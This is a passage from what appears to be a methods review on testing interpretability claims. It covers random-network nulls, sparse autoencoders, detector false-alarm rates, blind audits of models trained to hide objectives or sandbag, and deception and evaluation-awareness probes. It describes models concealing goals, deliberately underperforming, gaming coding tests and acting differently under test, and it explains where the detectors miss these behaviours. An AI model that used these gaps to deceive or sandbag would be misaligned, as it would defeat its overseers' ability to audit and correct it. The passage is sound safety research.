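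In the sentiment test, a probe accuracy far above 50% was no evidence of learning. BERT may still have a learned representation of sentiment, since its advantage over random networks grew in the later layers and a test on 1,000 sentences could miss a modest one. The paper gives a similar warning about parts of speech. The layers that failed the test still contain that information, but much of it was already in the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

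The location experiment separates the two contributions. The researchers kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160m, a small open model, and randomised only the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. A probe after the random layers explained about 38%, and one after the trained layers explained somewhat more than that. This gain from training is smaller than the 25 standard deviations in the table suggest. That figure is the gain divided by the variation between random networks, so it can be large even for a small gain if those networks give nearly identical scores.

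Testing each layer separately brings back the look-elsewhere effect. With 100 random networks, no p-value can fall below 0.0099, but a Bonferroni correction over 12 layers requires 0.0042, so no layer could pass however strong its signal. The researcher could use at least 239 random networks instead, or put the layers on a common scale and record only the highest layer score from each network, as in the permutation test on the maximum.

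All three properties can be partly predicted from individual words, which makes random networks hard to outperform. The paper suggests adding a task where individual words don't help. Judging whether statements like "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" are true would be a reasonable candidate, because the answer depends on which city is paired with which country. If each city and each country appears equally often in true and false statements, adding up word scores cannot separate the true statements from the false ones, and a probe on a random network should do much worse.

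### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A probe needs labels, so its success on a random network might come from the labels and the words together. Sparse autoencoders don't use labels but have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each autoencoder was trained on 100 million tokens and had 64 times as many latents as the layer had activations, with 32 latents active at a time.

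They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- a model with every weight redrawn at random, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept;
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector for every token, so that the same word never had the same vector twice.

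Heap and colleagues scored the latents with a common automated procedure. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads passages where a latent is active and writes an explanation, such as "words about economic development". It then receives passages with some tokens marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the marks show where the latent is active. The score is an AUROC, averaged over 100 latents from each autoencoder.

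On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, and the control was near chance. The trained and randomised models were also much closer to each other than to the control on standard measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. The similarity depends on scale. Randomised versions of the 70-million-parameter model scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers.

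Individual latents show how a random network can score well. In one randomised model, Heap and colleagues found a latent that was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The automated explanation wrongly described it as active on nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Even so, a latent tied to one token is usually easy to describe. In the trained model, one latent was active on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

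Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens, which is low when a latent responds to one token and higher when it responds to many. Entropy rose with depth in trained models, but in randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Only the trained models had latents with both high entropy and high-scoring explanations. An average over 100 latents can easily hide them. The autoencoders on the largest model have 262,144 latents, and if 1% of those were abstract, a sample of 100 would contain about one.

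### A random network still carries its inputs

One could object that these networks were never empty. Heap and colleagues raise the point themselves: a random network still preserves or transforms the structure of its inputs, and an autoencoder may be describing that structure correctly. Their simplest argument is algebraic. Suppose the input **x** combines a few active features **z**, so that

**x** = D**z** + noise.

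Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

W**x** = WD**z** + W(noise).

The same few features are active, and only their directions have changed, so an autoencoder may still be able to recover them. The control fits this account. Once a word no longer had a consistent vector, an explanation of a latent had little to describe, and the scores fell to near chance.

Random networks may also add sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed unstructured random data through a small random network, the output was almost as easy to encode sparsely as the output from structured data. They did not determine which process matters more in language models. Either way, a score that a random network can match is weak evidence of learning, even if the latents describe something real.

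The type of data matters too. In earlier work on chess models, which Heap and colleagues discuss, autoencoders recovered far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, may not be sparse in the way language concepts are. They tested one family of language models on one text dataset, so the overlap they found may not extend to other kinds of network.

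Another check is whether the same latents reappear when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also obtained high explanation scores on a randomly initialised GPT-2, but the latents did not reappear after retraining. In this case, agreement between runs therefore distinguished trained from random networks when explanation scores did not.

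Structure can also come from the weights when the input has none. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) fed 1.3 million samples of pure noise to CLIP, a trained vision model, and fitted autoencoders to its activations. When the researchers showed the model real photographs, many of the latents responded to consistent, recognisable concepts. Heap and colleagues' control also combined a trained model with noise, but it scored near chance because they used noise in the evaluation too. Noise input is therefore a poor null for claims about what a network has learned, because the network still has its learned weights.

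### Earlier controls for saliency maps and probes

Researchers were using random networks as controls well before sparse autoencoders became popular. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that matter to a classifier. They randomised the classifier's weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and checked whether the maps changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation stayed the same even when every weight was random, while maps based on plain gradients changed. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced maps that looked much like those of the failing methods. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, and maps from some methods still looked plausible.

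A method can fail such a check because of the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a test using images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version. Its maps for the trained network highlighted the relevant object, and its maps for the random network were visibly different. The original failure still matters to anyone who used the method on ordinary photographs, but it does not show that the maps never depend on the model.

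A probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network's representations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and training the probe to predict it. The tags follow no linguistic rule, so the probe has to memorise them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

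On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Its high score on random tags shows that it could have memorised most of its answers, although the two probes did about equally well on real tags. The control also helped separate trained from untrained networks. A linear probe scored 96.3% on real tags with an untrained network and 96.6% with ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity, the gap between its scores on real and random tags, was 20.6 points with the untrained network and 31.4 with ELMo. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the untrained network relied more heavily on the identity of each word.

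Selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on a control task with random tags, has a weakness as a measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on real tags. That gap would have ranked it the worst of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy measures only the probe. Random tags still depend on word identity, which the network represents, so a high control score may reflect how clearly the network represents words.

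Researchers still use control tasks, and they design the labels around a known shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would succeed when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. The real probes scored higher than this control in all 50 cases, with an average AUROC difference of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another.

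The truth probes that tracked compliance with instructions could be highly selective, because compliance is a real signal and random labels would not match it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore overstates the evidence when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property being probed for.

### Choosing a null

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several kinds of null and recommends that researchers report which one they used, because each tests a different claim. The table shows what five of them keep and what researchers can learn from each.

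| Null | What stays the same | Question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | Could the search or a flexible probe reach this score by chance? |
| Random rotation of one layer's activations | All distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on particular neurons, or would any set of axes do? |
| One block of the network reinitialised | All other learned weights | Did this block learn something that contributes to the result? |
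| All weights randomised | The architecture and the inputs | Did training produce the feature? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | Did the feature appear along with the ability it is supposed to explain? |

Shuffling labels takes little compute, but the probe on the random BERT could pass this test because words do correlate with sentiment. When a researcher tests many concepts at once, the shuffle should preserve the relations between them. *ConceptTracer* (2026) reorders all concept labels in the same way, so labels that tend to occur together still do after shuffling.

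Randomly rotating the activations cannot test an ordinary linear probe. If Q is the rotation, θ the probe's weights and **h** the activations, then (Qθ)·(Q**h**) = θ·**h**, so the probe can rotate along with the activations and score exactly as before. Rotation is useful for testing claims about individual neurons. If the best axis in a randomly rotated space matches a concept as well as the claimed neuron does, the neuron's match doesn't show that its axis is special.

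Reinitialising one block can give misleading results whether the score stays high or falls. Transformers add each block's output to its input, so a signal from earlier layers can bypass the randomised block and keep the score high. The score may also fall even if the block did not compute the feature, because later layers receive activations unlike those in training.

Randomising all the weights requires some care over their scale. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, models with redrawn weights resembled the trained models more closely than untrained models did. The redrawn weights matched the trained weights in overall size, and Heap and colleagues speculate that this explains the closer resemblance, since the size may change greatly during training. A researcher who used only the untrained model for comparison could mistake an effect of scale for an effect of learning.

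Comparing a trained model with a randomly initialised one sometimes shows that training produced only part of a pattern. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found that the overall expanding shape of activations in language, vision and audio models also appears with random weights, but the finer banding inside it comes from training. Even then, the comparison does not show which part of training was responsible. *Flag Varieties* (2026) measured the overlap between the subspaces used by different attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. A randomly initialised GPT-2 scored 0.083, the value expected for random subspaces, and trained models scored higher. The paper notes that a model trained on a simpler task might also score higher.

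A partly trained checkpoint is a stricter null because it has already learned word statistics and some grammar. It is useful when the model acquires an ability at a known point in training, because the researcher can compare checkpoints from before and after that point. But the earlier checkpoint may already contain an early form of the feature, so a small difference between the two would not mean that the detection was false.

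None of these networks is ideal for testing a claim about deception. A random network cannot deceive, but it also cannot write a sentence, so it differs from a deceptive model in almost every respect. A better null would be a model with the same abilities as the deceptive one but without the training that produced the deception.

A null can also fail for technical reasons. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) compared directions associated with moral concepts with random directions drawn to match the covariance of the activations. On one Qwen model, the 95th percentile of the null was 0.92, close to the maximum, so even a real moral direction could hardly stand out. The researchers traced the problem to this null and model type, and their permutation tests were unaffected. A non-significant result from a null like this gives no information about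 the feature, so researchers should run a positive control first.

### What a null can and cannot catch

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways an explanation of a network can fail. One of these, estimation error, covers results that change with the random seed, the dataset or the tuning, as well as failure to correct for multiple tests. If the researcher repeats the entire search on each random network, the resulting null distribution shows how often the search alone produces a result this strong. Measuring how much the explanation of the trained network would vary with new data or another seed requires separate, repeated runs on the trained network.

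Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. For example, a researcher may use a linear probe when the network encodes the property in a curved pattern. The probe could still fit the trained network better than a random one. Misspecification shows up as error that remains after fitting, so the researcher needs to report that error alongside the p-value.

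The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems. It arises when several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Suppose two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Removing B doesn't change the output, so A alone seems to explain it, but the same is true of B alone. Both explanations could beat every random network, so the null would not distinguish them. In this example, setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, which rules out the explanation that involves only B, and the same test on B rules out the other. But in a large network, researchers may not know which interventions would separate the explanations.

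The remaining failure is measuring one thing and making a claim about another. The paper's example is treating a probe's ability to decode a concept as evidence that the network computes it. Running the method on random networks exposes many of these errors, as it did with sentiment in BERT. It does not expose a learned signal with the wrong label, such as compliance with instructions mistaken for truth, because a random network has learned neither compliance nor truth.

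## Testing detectors on models with a feature planted on purpose

To test whether a detector can find a hidden feature, researchers train a model to have a particular objective, secret or behaviour, then ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it. This model serves as a positive control, which a random network can't do because it has no concealed objective to find.

Testing only models with a planted feature measures missed detections but not false alarms. An investigator looking for planted deception could get a perfect score by calling every model deceptive. To measure false alarms, models without the feature must go through the same investigation, and the investigator must not know which models have it.

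### What an alarm is worth

A detector's sensitivity is how often it flags models that have the feature, and its false-positive rate is how often it flags clean models. The probability that a flagged model has the feature depends on both rates and on how common the feature is.

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a concealed objective, and a detector has 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. Among 100,000 models, 100 have the objective, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 clean models, which is 999. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9%. In general,

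P(feature | alarm) = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

where s is the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate, the share of models that have the feature. Perfect sensitivity would barely help, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would make about 49% of alarms right. On a test set with equal numbers of planted and clean models, 99% of the original detector's alarms would be right, so that figure says little about how it would do in use.

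An alarm is worth following up even if it only raises the probability of a concealed objective from 0.1% to about 9%. If a second detector with the same error rates also flagged the model, the probability would rise to about 90%. This holds only if the detectors make their errors independently, which isn't the case for two probes that respond to the same quirk of phrasing.

A low false-positive rate is also hard to establish. If a detector raises no false alarms on three clean models, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean models with no false alarms, and few studies test close to that many. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) tested a detector for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a classifier's output) on 48 clean models and got 12 false alarms, a rate of 25%. If one in 1,000 models had a backdoor, a detector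 with that rate would be right in only 0.4% of its alarms, even if it caught every backdoor. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. In this study, an alarm started an automatic repair, which lowered the clean models' accuracy by 2.7 points on average and by at most 4.7.

### Blind audits

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential blind audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the objective of getting high scores from its reward model, the automated grader used during training, and then trained it to conceal this. Three of four blind teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. One way to find it was to inspect which sparse autoencoder latents were active, according to Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) in *The Model Organism Lottery*. Three successes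 in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%, and all four attempts were on the same model. The audit provides no false-positive rate because the teams were not given any models without a hidden objective.

*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the investigation many times. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring one country's interests, in Llama 3.3 70B. They made four versions of each, or 56 models in all. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Two further kinds of training discouraged the models from confessing. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with each model and could use one other tool. It then submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted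 behaviour. The agent did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling the start of the answer, many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
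| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use the model's internals. On the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered it by 3 to 4 points. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. In their one clear success, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with them and in 1 of 16 without. The model with this bias was among the 12 on which Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools, so this result may be inflated. Two of the prompting tools found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs.

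A run can fail even when the tool finds relevant evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder showed latents for competitive programming formats, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The success rates therefore measure the tool and the agent together, and a more capable agent might do better with the same evidence.

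All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so *AuditBench* cannot measure false alarms either. A run counts as a success even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong, and on a model with no planted behaviour all ten could be wrong. This matters for at least one of the tools, because models steered towards honesty often reported misalignment they did not have.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared two models that sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on a test, and three clean models. Some of the clean models had odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use deception probes, followed by 80 hours in which it could also train the models.

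| Model | Truth | Blue team's credence in sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Clean | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. One of the models, Yew, was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing, and the team had the original as a known clean reference. The team expected the apparently larger model to be more capable, so it mistook ordinary failures for deliberate ones.

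Three false alarms on three clean models do not give a usable false-positive rate. The red team had designed the clean models to be confusing, and in a trial game with simpler models, the blue team raised no false alarms on three clean ones and caught one of two sandbaggers. The credences are probably exaggerated too, because the blue team had to put at least 90% on a sandbagger to win. But the game shows how much a study can miss without clean models. If the first phase had included only Cedar and Oak, the blue team would have scored one out of two, and nobody would have learned that it also suspected all three clean models.

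In the second phase, the team trained models on a single correct answer from a test and checked whether their scores jumped. It ran out of time to train Yew. The method exposed Cedar, but it also raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 points. The reference model gained 10 points on another test, so the team could not treat a gain of that size as proof of sandbagging.

### Probes for deception

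The blue team modeled its deception probes on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). It told a model to play an honest or a dishonest character, added a true or false statement, and trained a probe to tell the two conditions apart. The probe scores were clearly raised on Cedar, the one model the team had declared safe. The team did not trust the scores enough to act on them, and had some reason not to, because the probes also responded to double negatives in Baobab and Oak. Maple's scores looked suspicious as well, but only compared with a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared when Taylor and colleagues later used a larger and more varied set. A probe's false-positive rate therefore depends on the text the researcher uses as the baseline for normal behavior.

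A weak detector can still have a high AUROC, the usual summary score for a probe, because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would produce far too many false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents at work and obtained an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting falsification. The probe caught 56.8% of the cases when the threshold was set for a 2% false-positive rate, and 18.9% when it was set for 1%.

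Even those figures overstate the probe's performance, because the false-positive rate is per turn and the detection rate is per trajectory, the full record of an agent's task. If a clean trajectory has 20 turns, each with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 33%. This is the look-elsewhere effect across turns instead of latents. The probe read the activations of a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed records produced by Gemini. Its success therefore shows that the text contained signs of falsification, but doesn't show that Gemini represented its own deception internally.

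Truth and deception probes have had mixed results in new settings. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites two studies in which the average AUROC fell to about 0.37, well below chance. The paper suggests that the probes confuse truth with compliance, as von Klinski and colleagues found in other probes. This is a simpler explanation than the model no longer representing the truth. A probe trained only on compliant, correct answers is a probe for the prescribed answer as well as for truth. When the instructions prescribe a false answer, the labels for the two are opposite, so the two AUROCs add up to one. A probe that scores 0.37 for truth therefore scores 0.63 for the prescribed answer.

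Refitting can also make the results look inconsistent. On one prompt variant, a refitted probe and an unchanged one both scored perfectly on held-out examples of compliant answers, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 respectively on the same deceptive examples. An apparent difference between deception learned through rewards and deception on instruction did not reappear in the paper's tests on other model families matched for behaviour.

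Better training data can fix some failures. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that changes of style broke ordinary deception probes, but that probes trained on several styles scored between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles they had not seen. With these probes, larger models no longer seemed harder to probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, more than the training data or the layer. Choosing a single probe for all kinds of deception raised AUROC by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108, but some of that gain may be luck, since the researchers picked the winners by their test results. On synthetic data, probes matched to a known type of deception often beat the baseline without being picked this way.

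All of these error rates depend on the "deceptive" examples being labelled correctly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a model says something in order to create a false belief. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only have learned a reflex, which the paper compares to an opossum playing dead.

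Role-play creates a similar ambiguity. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from a common honesty benchmark, in which it was a secret agent hiding a security breach from the President, it answered with lines of dialogue and descriptions of its posture. It may have been writing fiction without intending to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what a model believes. Gemini models told that they were Qwen, a rival model, were so hard to convince otherwise that the researchers think "lying about its identity" is the wrong description.

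Even after planting the deception, researchers still have to check what the trained model believes. They can label examples by the model's written reasoning, but a detector tested this way might recognise only deception stated explicitly in that reasoning. Counting role-play as deception can greatly distort a reported error rate. If a probe catches 95% of role-played lies but only 40% of strategic ones, its sensitivity would appear to be 89.5% on a test set in which nine out of ten "deceptive" examples are role-play.

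This objection is weaker if a developer only wants to catch known falsehoods, whatever the motive. The developer then doesn't need labels for intent, but still needs to know what the model believes. According to the paper, probes trained on simple lies may also work on strategic ones, but nobody can currently test this.

### Probes for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its results may not predict how it will act in deployment, so researchers have trained probes to detect that recognition. The usual training data pairs benchmark questions with real user requests. Benchmark questions have a distinctive layout, often with four lettered options, so a probe could learn to detect the layout instead.

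Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a prompt's purpose from its format by rewriting real user requests as benchmark questions and adding conversational prompts from a test dataset. She trained one probe on Llama 3.1 8B in the usual way and another on all four combinations of purpose and format. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

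| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in conversational format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests in conversational format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe responded almost entirely to formatting. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone without changing their layout produced almost no false alarms, so formal language was not triggering the probe.

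The second probe appears to fix the problem, but the evidence for that is weaker. Its test examples came from the same four sources as its training examples, and all the conversational tests came from one dialogue dataset, so it could have learned to recognise the sources. Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from safety benchmarks, which are certainly tests, and neither probe flagged any of them. Earlier work by Nguyen and colleagues found that their probes consistently flagged safety benchmarks, so probes for the same property can produce opposite results on similar material.

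Matching the training prompts more closely may help. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair had the same task, style and length, and differed only in wording that indicated a test or ordinary use. According to the paper, such a probe is unlikely to capture unrelated features. But the choice of wording can determine the result. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) combined identical tasks with several ways of announcing a test and several ways of suggesting ordinary use. Published studies disagreed on whether evaluation awareness rises or falls with model size, and the paper reproduced both results by changing the prompts. The ranking of the models also changed with the prompts. Adding more test questions would therefore not resolve the disagreement, but averaging over many prompts could.

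### From planted features to natural ones

Detection rates on planted models are useful for safety only if they carry over to features that arise in ordinary training. One reason to doubt this is that planting a feature can leave traces that have little to do with the feature itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 planted models with the originals from which they were made. They ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

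δ = average of (**h**_planted − **h**_original)

Adding δ to the planted model's activations made it write text resembling its training data. For example, a model trained on false facts about cakes wrote about baking when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. An AI agent that could see these results identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had only 50 exchanges with the two versions of each model.

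The cause appears to be overfitting. When Minder and colleagues removed the difference, the planted models became worse at predicting their special training data, and two of the three tested became better at predicting ordinary text. Broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace of this kind. A method that succeeds on narrowly trained models may therefore be detecting traces of the narrow training.

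Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the planting method matters. They used seven training methods to give small models three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. To check for false positives, they scored its answers for each quirk against the other two and found very few matches.

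Investigators using the activation oracle identified the quirk about 41% of the time on average. They identified it about 11% of the time in models that had acquired it during a reconstruction of their normal training, which was the closest of the seven methods of planting a quirk to a natural origin. Reshuffling the training data made little difference, so chance variation between training runs probably does not explain the gap. The ranking of the other six methods changed from one quirk to another.

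Mixing in unrelated training data is a less reliable way to make planted models realistic than it first seemed. Minder and colleagues found that even one unrelated example for every ten special ones greatly reduced the traces. Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts of each. In their eight comparisons with the activation oracle, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four.

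Planting can also make a feature unrealistically hard to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models that followed a secret rule in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. The models followed their rules, but they had become worse at general conversation, and their written reasoning no longer resembled the original model's. Wang and colleagues retrained them on the same rules with a gentler method. The logit lens, a tool that translates intermediate activations into words, became most useful for identifying the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. None of the 11 earlier studies they reviewed had fully reported how planting affected general conversation.

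Minder and colleagues compared models with up to 32 billion parameters, but the yes-or-no models and those with the three quirks had only one or two billion, and most of the planted features were harmless. The size of either effect in a much larger model with a dangerous objective is therefore unknown. But because the two effects work in opposite directions, a detection rate from planted models is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate for naturally arising features.

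## Selecting features with a stated false discovery rate

Researchers can count a detector's errors when they have planted the feature themselves. Nobody knows the right answers for the latents of an ordinary model, but researchers can still select latents in a way that limits the expected share of false ones. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this if every latent has an accurate p-value and the latents are only mildly dependent. Those conditions are hard to guarantee in a large dictionary, so researchers have begun to adapt two newer methods, knockoffs and e-values, to sparse autoencoders. Knockoffs compare each latent with a synthetic copy. E-values measure evidence as the winnings from a bet, which lets researchers stop collecting data at any time.

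### Comparing latents with synthetic copies

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* uses model-X knockoffs to find latents linked to sentiment in layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The data are 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The layer's autoencoder has 32,768 latents, and the paper keeps the 512 with the highest average activation.

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent that meets two conditions. Swapping any set of latents with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all 1,024 variables unchanged. The copies must also add no information about the label beyond what the originals carry, which holds if the researcher generates them without looking at the labels. The null hypothesis for a latent is that it adds no information about the label once the other latents are known. If that is true, the latent can look more useful than its copy only by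 chance.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate the covariance matrix Σ of the 512 latents, which records how strongly each pair varies together.
2. Generate a copy of each latent from Σ and random noise.
3. Train one logistic regression to predict the label from all the latents and all the copies, with a penalty that pushes weak weights to zero.
4. Subtract the size of each copy's weight from the size of its original's weight: W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|.
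5. Select every latent for which W_j is at least τ.

For a target false discovery rate q, the threshold τ is the smallest t that satisfies

(1 + number of latents with W_j ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W_j ≥ t) ≤ q

A latent with no link to the label is as likely to score −0.3 as +0.3. The number of latents at or below −t therefore estimates how many false ones lie at or above t, and the fraction estimates the share of selected latents that are false. The extra 1 in the numerator makes the estimate slightly conservative and is needed for the proof.

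With q set to 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the procedure selected 129 latents. The formula implies that at most 11 latents scored −0.158 or lower, because a twelfth would have raised the fraction from 9.3% to 10.1%. The 10% target applies to the average share of false positives over repeated runs, so a particular list can contain a larger share. The paper overstates this guarantee when it suggests that researchers could report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives".

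### What the 10% target assumes

The theorem behind model-X knockoffs makes no assumption about how the label depends on the latents, but it requires the researcher to know the joint distribution of the latents themselves. The paper replaces that unknown distribution with a normal one and generates the copies as

**X̃** = **X**(I − Σ⁻¹S) + **U**Lᵀ

Here **X** holds the activations with their averages subtracted, one row per sentence, and **U** is random normal noise. S is a diagonal matrix with s in every diagonal entry, and L satisfies LLᵀ = 2S − SΣ⁻¹S. The copies then have the same covariances with one another as the originals do, and each copy has the same covariance with the other latents as its original does. The covariance between a latent and its own copy is the latent's variance minus s.

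Latents are never negative and are exactly zero when inactive, so they are not normally distributed. The latent with the third-highest score was active on 5.2% of the sentences, whereas a normally distributed copy has a different value on every sentence. Swapping the two would visibly change the data, so the first condition for a knockoff fails. The paper acknowledges the normal approximation in its abstract, but in its list of contributions it claims a guarantee that needs no assumption of normality.

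This may do little harm where the latents are related roughly linearly, since the regression is linear too, but it can do harm elsewhere. Suppose the chance that a review is positive jumps when latent A becomes active and then rises slowly as A gets stronger, and suppose latent B switches on at a constant strength whenever A does. B adds nothing once A is known, so selecting B is an error. But a linear classifier cannot represent the jump using A alone, so it will also use B. B's copy has the same covariance with A but does not switch on exactly when A does, so B is reliably more useful to the classifier than its copy.

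The covariance matrix is also an estimate, with 131,328 distinct entries computed from the same 4,096 sentences. The construction limits s to twice the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, which is close to zero if any of the latents nearly duplicate each other. With the paper's settings, s could be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.95. A very small s makes every copy almost identical to its original, so the comparison misses real signals.

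Statisticians have developed remedies for some of these problems. *SelectPFN* (2026) cites deep knockoffs, which use a neural network to generate copies of variables that are not normally distributed, and a technique that combines many sets of copies. Combining sets would help here because the 129 selections come from one set, generated with one random seed, and another set would give a somewhat different list.

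A researcher could test the guarantee by simulating labels from a few known latents, running the procedure and counting the false selections. Shuffling the real labels would be a weaker test because it removes every real signal, and in the example above B becomes a false selection only because A has a real signal.

### What filtering does to the claim

The procedure is still valid after the filter reduces 32,768 latents to 512, because the filter ignores the labels. However, the null hypothesis for each latent becomes "no information about the label, given the other 511 latents", and this can be false just because the latent is correlated with one that the filter removed. For example, if the filter drops a latent that is active only on the word "awful", a more general latent for negative adjectives may look informative in its place.

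The target also applies only to the 1.6% of the dictionary that passed the filter. Ranking by average activation favours latents that are active on many sentences, so it tends to remove rare and specific ones. A latent that is active only when a model is deceiving someone would probably be removed.

The paper concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious. The second claim doesn't follow, because an informative latent can miss the threshold when there is too little data. The signs of the scores suggest that more than 25% are informative. Of the 512 scores, 332 were positive and at most 180 were negative. If the method's assumptions hold, uninformative latents should split evenly between positive and negative scores, so the surplus of about 150 positive scores must come mostly from informative latents.

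Uninformative latents produce negative scores by chance, and the threshold formula depends on this, yet the paper also interprets the latents with the most negative scores as misleading patterns. It reports that selected latents had scores 5.4 times the typical magnitude of a rejected latent's score. Selecting by score always creates a gap like this, even in pure normal noise, where taking the top quarter would give a ratio of about 2.

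### Betting on the effect of an ablation

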